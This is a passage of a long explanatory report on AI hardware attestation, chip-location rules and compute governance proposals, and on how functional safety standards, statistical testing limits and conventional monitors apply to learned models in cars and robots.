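Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into their data-centre processors. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that hosts it, describes the design as fully open source and says its circuit design, read-only code and firmware have all had a security audit. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft post, reports "broad adoption" but gives no number of devices. The post puts the complete subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates. Excluding memory and assuming four transistors per gate, that is less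 than 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, so chip area is hardly an obstacle.

Reviewers have found flaws in both designs. In 2023, the security company NCC Group spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra's firmware. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reported a high-risk flaw that could have let the chip verify one firmware image and run another. Caliptra's developers had fixed everything in the report by 13 October that year.

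A related flaw came to light three years later. NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how altered firmware could run while attestation still reported the approved version. An attacker would first have needed control of another part of the chip, and Caliptra rated the severity as medium. But the flaw was in the read-only code, which no update can replace once a chip has left the factory. This kind of error is also the most serious for attestation, because the reported version matches the approved one exactly.

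In the largest recent search for bugs, MacDonald and colleagues gave AI agents each project's threat model and had them write tests to reproduce what they found. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, 46 in Caliptra's code, 8 in OpenTitan and 10 in a related firmware project. The number of distinct bugs is probably lower, because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware, which may have counted some bugs more than once. When two or more maintainers judged the same finding, they agreed only about half the time, mainly because one maintainer gave less weight to missing safeguards that an attacker could not exploit without another flaw. Several authors had worked at Google and one works on Caliptra, so the review was not fully independent.

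More bugs almost certainly remain. The best run found 17 of a separate set of 34 known bugs, and in five scans with one model, 16 of the 25 issues found appeared in only one scan. These results don't show that open designs are worse than closed ones, whose bug records are rarely public.

Source review also cannot establish how the manufactured chip behaves. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering and production samples of OpenTitan with Google and lowRISC, and its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures. The institute's laboratory site is certified to the highest level of Common Criteria, an international security standard, according to its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, but that certificate does not cover OpenTitan.

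### Attestation on data-centre AI chips

Cloud customers have reason to want attestation because they send private data and valuable model weights to machines that someone else controls. Confidential computing encrypts this material while the machine processes it, so the cloud operator cannot read it, and attestation lets the customer check the machine before sending anything. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential computing for graphics processors (GPUs) with the H100 generation of chips.

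*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, and uses it to sign reports on its state. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that second key up to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values downloaded from another NVIDIA service. If any record does not match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

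The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, so even a valid one doesn't show which model is running. The program that loads the model runs on the main processor, inside an encrypted virtual machine, and that processor produces its own report. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, the verifier therefore checks the two reports together.

A customer who accepts the result relies on NVIDIA for the keys, the reference values and the revocation list. Alternatives are incomplete. *EnclaveX*, for example, used an open-source verifier that did not fully support the measurements of NVIDIA's H200. Most of the GPU's security system is also closed. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register addresses that a host computer can try to read. With the confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned a value, and the researchers could not determine the purpose of most of them because NVIDIA publishes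 no specification. OpenTitan and Caliptra have public source code, which the researchers could have checked.

### Location checks in US law

Some policymakers want chips to prove where they are, as well as what software they run. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved chips there through third countries. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that existing attestation establishes a chip's identity and firmware but not where the machine is.

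A server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because congestion also causes delay. The chip must sign its answer with its own key, or a different machine could reply in its place.

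The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. The May 2025 version required location verification within 180 days of the act becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a one-year deadline and a list of acceptable mechanisms that includes periodic on-site audits, so the Commerce Department could choose a method that doesn't change the chip.

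Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed that act, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes (2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), the software estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delay, and runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA has not said what happens to a company that refuses to install it.

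Some critics find the bill too weak, and others find it too burdensome. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the year's delay is too long and that owners can move smuggled chips before an announced audit. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, argues that tracking and the other proposed controls would raise costs and drive customers to Chinese suppliers, and cites the chip industry's description of the mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It compares them to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under arms-export rules, after which foreign makers advertised satellites without American parts. The comparison is a fair warning about sales, but the claim that the mechanisms are untested is weaker now that NVIDIA requires one of its customers to use them. Privacy is another objection, because a record of where every chip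 is and who operates it is commercially sensitive, and foreign buyers may not want an American company or agency to hold it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal would let chips enforce rules as well as report on themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small supervising processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists possible uses, such as counting the computation in a training run, limiting the size of a dataset or allowing only licensed work.

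Enforcing a limit on training compute is harder than attesting one machine. Suppose several states agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 7,900 years to reach the cap, but 16,000 such chips would take six months. A violation could not be detected from one chip's count, so the supervising processors would have to combine their counts across the cluster and determine which work belonged to the same run.

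As of 2026, this is still a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that ordinary computers already use many of the necessary components, but that researchers have yet to work out how to adapt them and protect them from tampering. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects the full mechanism mainly in new chips, so older ones would run for years with few guarantees or none. During that time, anyone who wanted to avoid the rules could use existing hardware.

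A processor that can read every instruction can also read trade secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes having the processor prove a narrow claim, such as "this run stayed under the limit", without revealing the model or data. The proposal makes the rules updateable because AI changes quickly, but anyone who can change the rules can also change what the processor discloses or stop the chip from working. An intruder with the update keys would have this power over every chip that accepts them. Physical attacks are another risk, especially if the chip's owner is a government with its own laboratories.

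States would also have to agree on who holds those keys. If one government held them, others would have reason to fear that it could shut down their data centres in a crisis. Requiring several governments to approve each update would reduce that danger, but any of them could then block an urgent repair. Publishing the design would let every state read the rules and look for hidden functions. To confirm that a factory in another country had built the published design, states would still need a trusted way to inspect the factory or samples of its chips.

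## How standards treat learned models

Attestation can show that a robot is running the approved model file, but someone must first decide whether the model is safe enough to approve. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set out how to judge software that people wrote from a specification, and many of their checks are of little use for assessing a learned model. Standards committees have responded with a technical report on which methods still work, a revision of IEC 61508, and a specification for AI in cars.

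### Why the software rules fit badly

The technical report is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It provides information but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged in 2024, under the same title.

Safety standards expect developers to trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. For a learned model, the choice of training data largely replaces the specification. TR 5469 gives the example of a safety goal to detect all pedestrians on the road. Nobody can list every form a pedestrian may take, such as a person in a wheelchair, so developers supply many labelled images, and training produces a rule from them. An assessor may therefore find images of people in wheelchairs but no written requirement to detect them.

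Reviewing the code reveals little about how the model will behave, because the code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image. The result also depends on millions of learned numbers, so engineers can confirm that the arithmetic is correct and still not know how the model will classify a wheelchair.

Test coverage is a weak measure of how well a neural network has been tested. IEC 61508 lists tests that execute every statement and every branch of a program. A neural network typically has no branching statements, so a single image can execute nearly all of its code. Coverage would then be close to 100%, but the engineers would know only how the network handles that one image.

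Corrections to a learned model are also hard to isolate. In ordinary software, engineers usually give each hazard its own countermeasure and test it separately. But adding wheelchair images to a neural network's training set may also change how it responds to bicycles, so engineers have to repeat the other tests.

An annex to TR 5469 goes through the software measures in IEC 61508 and considers which of them suit AI:

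| Measure | Library code that runs the model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Tracing requirements | Applicable | Sometimes difficult |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions | Hardly possible for the whole |
| Probabilistic and performance tests | Applicable | Applicable |
| Analysing and retesting changes | Applicable | Applicable |

Most of an AI product's software can therefore follow the existing rules. The difficulty is concentrated in the model and its data.

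### Hazards without a fault

A model can also make a dangerous mistake when nothing has malfunctioned, as when a camera system takes a shadow for a pedestrian. ISO 26262 leaves out these cases, but ISO 21448 covers them as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a functional insufficiency combines with a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a limit in the specification or the technology, such as a camera network that learned little about worn lane markings. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes the limit, such as low sun on a wet road. Engineers can improve the function or narrow its operational design domain, which is the stated set of roads, weather and speeds in which it is meant to work. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

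*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same function. The paper, by researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyses a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. AI software uses sensor data to decide whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering.

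Under ISO 26262, they rated unintended activation as QM, the level with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause severe injuries (S2) and that fewer than 99% of drivers would avoid (C2). Those two ratings give QM under ISO 26262 only if the situation arises no more than a few times a year. ISO 21448 still requires engineers to assess the remaining risk.

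Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that carmakers should perform SOTIF analysis on AI components even if they are rated QM. Their example supports this, but they assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it. They propose confirming the car's location with several kinds of sensing before the driver may let go of the wheel.

ISO 21448 leaves it to engineers to justify how much risk is acceptable. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, one option is to require that the system be at least as safe as a competent driver or the system it replaces. Another is to require that its benefits outweigh any new risks. Engineers then convert the chosen principle into measurable targets for simulations and road tests.

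The standard discusses machine learning in an annex but was not written mainly for learned models. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues say in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives specific guidance on models that people cannot inspect and whose behaviour depends on data.

### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI components by how well existing safety methods fit them:

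- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the component under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

One product can contain components of different classes. The libraries that run a neural network are usually class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

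The report also grades what the AI is for:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions, such as some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot |
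| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation |

At levels A1 to C, class I components follow existing standards, class II components need additional requirements, and class III components have no accepted route. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. Level D is also the only level where the scheme allows a model to keep learning in use.

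TR 5469 does not classify a lane-keeping network, a maintenance predictor or a large language model, but its definitions suggest where each belongs.

A lane-keeping network that finds road markings and steers the car belongs at A1 because it can act automatically in a system that could injure someone. It fits class II because people can label lane markings and the carmaker can restrict the function to certain roads and weather, so engineers can define correct answers and test for them. The report gives the same classification to a car's camera-perception network and to a network that estimates distances for a warehouse robot's protective stop.

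The level of a maintenance predictor depends on what people do with its predictions. Suppose a factory uses a model to predict when the brake on a heavy press will wear out. If regular inspections continue and the model only prompts extra ones, level C fits. If the factory drops the inspections and relies on the model, a wrong prediction could leave a worn brake in service. The model is then part of the safety diagnostics, so A2 fits better, or A1 if the model can stop the press itself. A simple wear formula that engineers can check would be class I, and a neural network trained on vibration data would probably be class II.

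A large language model that turns spoken requests directly into robot movements would be A1 and class III. People can ask for anything in any words, so engineers cannot set clear limits on the inputs, and many requests have no single correct response to test against. The class III placement could change, because TR 5469 defines that class by the methods known when it appeared in January 2024.

A robot maker could still use the language model at level D. The model would propose movements, while separate conventional software enforced the speed limit and the protective stop. The maker would have to show that the model could not interfere with that software.

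Using the language model to write the protective-stop code would count as level B1. Read literally, the scheme has no accepted route for a class III tool at that level either. This seems stricter than necessary, because the result is ordinary code that engineers can review and test under the existing rules.

The scheme's main weakness is the boundary between classes II and III. A component is in class II if suitable methods exist, but TR 5469 does not specify how much evidence is needed to show that a method is suitable, and it does not connect the classes to safety integrity levels. Two competent assessors could therefore put the same network in different classes.

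### Evidence from data to output

For components that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 proposes a "three-stage realization principle". The first stage is acquiring data. The second is inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, which includes training. The third is processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, find methods that can demonstrate them, and set acceptance criteria. For the lane-keeping network, this could produce the following plan:

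| Stage | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | Do glare and dirt distort the camera's images? | Tests with disturbed images |
| Inducing knowledge | Do the images and labels represent the intended roads? | Counts by road type and weather, repeated labelling |
| Producing outputs | Does the network notice unfamiliar conditions? | Tests on roads outside the training data |

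The second stage can be detailed. In the car example in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third labels a random 10% of the images. The example specifies different road types and weather conditions but only daytime images, so the data would not support a claim about driving at night.

Engineers also need to decide which combinations of conditions the data must contain. If they describe every road image by ten attributes, such as weather, road type and the height of the sun, and each attribute has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. An annex to TR 5469 describes pair-wise coverage as one target, in which every pair of values from two different attributes occurs together at least once. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so the data must cover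 only 720 combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen images are enough to do this.

But such a set may contain no image that combines worn markings, a wet road and low sun. Covering every group of three values raises the number of combinations to cover from 720 to 7,680. The annex leaves the choice to engineers, who should consider how the system will be used and how severe the risk is. One image of each combination also cannot establish a low error rate, which is a statistical question.

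### The third edition of IEC 61508

TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring AI into the main standard. The 2025 draft of part 1, as BSI reproduces its scope, uses the same three classes under the name "software technology classes":

- The standard applies to class I software.
- It applies to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements in another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
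- The concept of a safety integrity level (SIL) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

The draft therefore provides no way for class III software to comply, yet a chip that runs it can have a SIL. A supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor running a large language model. Buyers could easily misread that rating, which would cover failures of the processor but not the safety of the model's answers.

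The final vote on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, when IEC still listed part 1 as in development. IEC's summary of the final text mentions a clarification on AI and the technology classes but does not include the draft's three conditions. Companies should check the conditions in the published edition, since committees can change the wording between drafts.

Part 3, on software, will add requirements for regression testing, according to IEC. Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change, which is especially useful for a retrained model. Part 3 will also have an annex on "data driven systems". This annex appears to be about conventional software that engineers set up with data, and not about machine learning, because the headings in IEC's 2025 draft refer to configurable parameters.

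TS 22440 will matter more for learned models because it is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, says part 1 will cover three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function
- conventional safety functions that protect people from a system containing AI
- AI as a tool for developing safety functions

BSI describes the series as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

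TS 22440 is not finished. The comment period on a committee draft of part 3, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If TS 22440 comes out after the new IEC 61508, which is due in early 2027, and the 2025 conditions remain, developers of class II software will have to wait for the requirements they must use under IEC 61508.

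### ISO/PAS 8800 and a car battery

Carmakers already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI in series-production road vehicles except mopeds (ISO, 2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors.

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, tried it on a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. An underestimate is the dangerous error because the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and, in the worst case the study considers, release gas into the passenger compartment.

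#### Requirements and data

Engineers first derive safety requirements for the whole battery function under ISO 26262, then assign some of them to the AI system. One such requirement could limit how far the network's estimate of charge may fall below the true value. If the network cannot meet it, the engineers have to change the surrounding design, for example by restricting the operating conditions or adding a second way to estimate charge. The study does not set a numerical limit, so its test results cannot show whether the network is safe enough.

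ISO/PAS 8800 also requires attention to the training data, which should represent the conditions of use. Skoglund and colleagues used a network that other researchers had trained on six discharge cycles of one type of battery cell, and chose a version that performs well at 25 °C.

The training data contain only discharging, which is a large gap because the main hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results also illustrate what would happen during charging, and point out that too low an estimate at the end of a discharge is dangerous when charging begins. That argument is reasonable for a demonstration, but an assessor of a real car would need charging data, as well as data from cold, hot and aged batteries.

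#### Architecture

The design pairs the network with a simple conventional monitor that can block the network's estimate when voltage and temperature indicate danger. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. Skoglund and colleagues consider this a natural boundary between the two documents.

The boundary frees the network of all safety responsibility only if the monitor can catch every dangerous error. In the study, the network still has to handle signals that stick at a plausible value, readings with a constant offset, oscillating signals and readings outside the valid range.

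#### Verification

ISO/PAS 8800 allows several kinds of test, including statistical tests, searches for difficult inputs, and checks of how a network responds to disturbed data. Skoglund and colleagues demonstrated the last kind on a network that receives voltage, current and temperature as 64-bit numbers and uses 300 time steps for each estimate. They forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle, and repeated this for 62 bits of each input, for a total of 372 different faults.

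They measured each fault's effect as the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the network's estimates with and without the fault:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ is the normal estimate, ŷᵢ is the estimate with the fault, and n is the number of estimates. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. For bits stuck at 1, the effect also depended on the charge level:

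| Input | Bit with the largest effect | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44% charge |
| Current | 12 | Above about 72.6% charge |
| Temperature | 12 | Below 32.9% charge |

The way computers store numbers explains the voltage result. The software scales every input to between 0 and 1, and bits 2 to 12 set the size of the number. In a voltage reading of 0.8, bit 11 is already 1, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing. In a reading of 0.4, bit 11 is 0, so forcing it to 1 changes the reading to 1.6. The fault begins to change the reading only when the battery has discharged enough for the voltage reading to fall below 0.5, so a test on a nearly full battery would miss it.

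A simple range check would catch the reading of 1.6, because valid inputs never exceed 1. Some bits stuck at 0 are harder to detect because they turn 0.4 into a number close to zero, which is still in range. A very low voltage could make the battery look emptier than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error.

The temperature results show why engineers have to test the network as well as inspect its inputs. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, but the temperature errors affected the estimates least, apparently because the network gives temperature less weight.

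The study's error measures limit what its results show about safety. RMSE squares each difference, so an estimate 20 percentage points too high counts the same as one 20 points too low. Absolute deviation, the study's other measure, also ignores direction. Only an underestimate leads to the overcharging hazard, so a safety assessment would need to report overestimates and underestimates separately.

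#### Assurance argument and monitoring in use

Developers then combine their evidence in an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI system is safe enough for its stated use. For the battery, the argument would have to connect the limit on underestimates to suitable data, test results and proof that the monitor works. Skoglund and colleagues provide one kind of test result and leave evaluating the monitor to future work. Their study shows how the parts of ISO/PAS 8800 fit together, but it is not a completed assessment.

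The work continues after the car is sold, because the assumptions behind the training data can stop being true. A driver may take a car developed in mild weather to a much colder country, where the inputs differ from those in training. TR 5469 calls this data drift. As the battery ages, the same voltage and current can correspond to a different charge than before, which TR 5469 calls concept drift. Carmakers can look for both by comparing the network's estimates with slower, conventional measurements. If they retrain the network, they have to check that the new version has not become worse elsewhere.

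### From specification to standard

ISO has begun to replace its 2024 specification, ISO/PAS 8800, with a full international standard in several parts. It first planned a multi-part specification, but *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* shows that it dropped the proposal for part 2 in March 2026. On 7 October 2026, it registered two new projects under a different title, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define terms and concepts, and part 2 will set general requirements. Both parts still have to go through drafting, comments and votes, so carmakers will probably depend on ISO/PAS 8800 for some years.

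### What a certificate to ISO/PAS 8800 covers

Companies can already seek certificates to ISO/PAS 8800, which includes a clause on requirements for conformity (ISO, 2024). In May 2026, Synopsys, which sells chip-design software and ready-made circuit designs, announced that it had received one for a circuit block that encrypts network traffic.

The block contains no learned model, but a car's AI system may need it, for example to protect camera data on the way to the processor. Under the division Skoglund and colleagues describe, ISO 26262 applies to parts of an AI system that are not AI models. The certificate may help a chipmaker show that the block is suitable for an AI system, but it cannot show that a perception network will recognise a pedestrian, because nobody assessed such a network, its training data or its errors.

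A buyer who sees "certified to ISO/PAS 8800" should first ask what the certifier examined. If the certifier examined only a development process or a circuit, the carmaker still has to supply the evidence about the model. A certificate for a learned model would need to identify the exact version, the data used to develop it, the conditions in which it may operate and any monitor it depends on. Retraining would create a new version, and the certifier would have to decide which of the earlier evidence still applied.

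## What testing can show, and how monitors help

The most direct way to get evidence about a learned model is to run it for a long time and count its dangerous mistakes. This doesn't require understanding the model's internal numbers. But the most critical functions are expected to fail so rarely that confirming it this way would take far longer than any developer can wait. Engineers therefore often add a simpler monitor that can overrule the model.

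### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes dangerous errors at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each error is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for n hours without an error is e^(−λn). After n clean hours, engineers can ask how high λ could be before such a record became implausible. If they count anything below a 5% chance as implausible, the limit is:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

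After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the system fails less often than about once every 333 hours, according to the rule of three.

The emergency brake's hardware must stay under 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating the same rate for the model by testing alone would take 3/10⁻⁸, or 300 million, failure-free hours. That is about 34,000 years of continuous driving for one vehicle, or 3.4 years for 10,000 vehicles. A single failure would raise the total to about 470 million hours.

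The calculation assumes that test conditions match those in use and that observers notice every failure. Test drives in Phoenix, for example, provide little evidence about driving in snow. It also assumes that trials are independent, but a model that misreads a junction in one camera frame will probably misread it in the next. Salako and Muhammad call this assumption approximate at best.

Finally, the system must stay the same. Retraining produces a different program, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero. If a company ran 10,000 vehicles round the clock and updated the model every month, each version would accumulate 7.3 million hours. That would support a claim of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 41 times the target. The old hours still provide some evidence, because the new version probably behaves like the old one in most situations. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical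 methods for carrying evidence across a change, including one that applies when developers can justify assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for a neural network, because correcting one error can introduce another.

### How researchers found the limit

Engineers knew about this problem long before learned models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that mattered would have taken between 45,000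 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that after a system has run for some time without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should give even odds that it will run equally long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure, for example, justify even odds on the next thousand. Claiming much more requires strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a development method with a proven record, and Littlewood and Strigini found little such evidence for software.

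Faster computers have since made long simulated tests practical. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept this but point out that confidence then depends on the simulator and on the program that judges the results. They also reject the common reading that they set one numerical limit for all software. How much testing can establish depends on the system and the budget.

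In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND estimated that demonstrating self-driving cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That threshold was too pessimistic for the more common injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts a comparison covering 7.1 million driverless miles, which found an injury-crash rate 80% below that of human drivers.

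Testing can expose a poor system much faster than it can confirm a good one. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for.

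### What 271 million driverless miles show

The largest public record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities. On 24 September 2026, it published results for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are the rates per million miles:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
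|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that US regulators require from operators of driverless cars. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark.

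The published differences imply three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. The exact Poisson interval, a standard method for counts of rare events that Waymo uses for its rates, gives a 95% range of about 0.002 to 0.032 such crashes per million miles. Even the upper end is 85% below the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

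The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, and its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower.

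Waymo also pools the miles driven by different software releases, because each release has too few to assess on its own. The results therefore describe an average of past versions, weighted towards recent ones, rather than the version on the road today. Waymo approves each new release through a separate safety review and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is much easier than showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's record amounts to about 13.6 million hours, less than 5% of the 300 million required to show that rate. Even with no failures in that time, the record would support a claim of only 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

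### A monitor that can overrule the model

Salako and Muhammad describe a common way round this limit, in which a "doer" proposes an action, a "checker" examines it and a "fallback" takes over if necessary. The doer is the learned model, and the checker is a simple conventional monitor, as in the ISO/PAS 8800 battery example.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the model proposes to keep going. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle by radar and compares it with the distance the car needs to stop:

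d = vt + v²/2a

At a speed v of 13.9 m/s, with a delay t of 0.2 seconds and braking a of 9 m/s², the stopping distance d is 13.5 metres. If the obstacle is farther away than d plus a safety margin, the monitor lets the model's command through. Otherwise it blocks the command and brings the car to a safe state, here a standstill, through a brake control path that does not depend on the model.

With a monitor, developers can make two modest claims instead of one that nobody could test. If the model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors, uncaught errors occur 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ times per hour. By the rule of three, testing the first claim takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous error, and testing the second takes about 30,000 staged errors, all caught by the monitor.

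The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's miss rate holds for the errors the model actually makes. Suppose the monitor uses the model's camera instead of radar. When the sun is low, glare causes some of the model's errors and also makes the monitor miss half of those errors. In all other conditions, the monitor still misses only one error in 10,000.

| Share of the model's errors caused by glare | Errors the monitor misses | Uncaught errors per hour |
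|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 0.51% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If glare causes one in a hundred of the model's errors, the combined system fails 51 times as often as multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Tests with staged errors would not reveal this unless the engineers included enough cases with low sun.

Testing two programs together is also unlikely to reveal whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years of testing.

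Experiments give good reason to expect such overlaps. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Low sun and fog are hard inputs for a car's neural network, and a second network given the same image would probably have trouble with them too.

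A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. An unnecessary emergency stop is a hazard, as in the motorway example, so engineers cannot simply make the monitor more sensitive. False alarms are also hard to count, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted. The result depends partly on the simulation they use.

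### FAME, a monitor for a pedestrian detector

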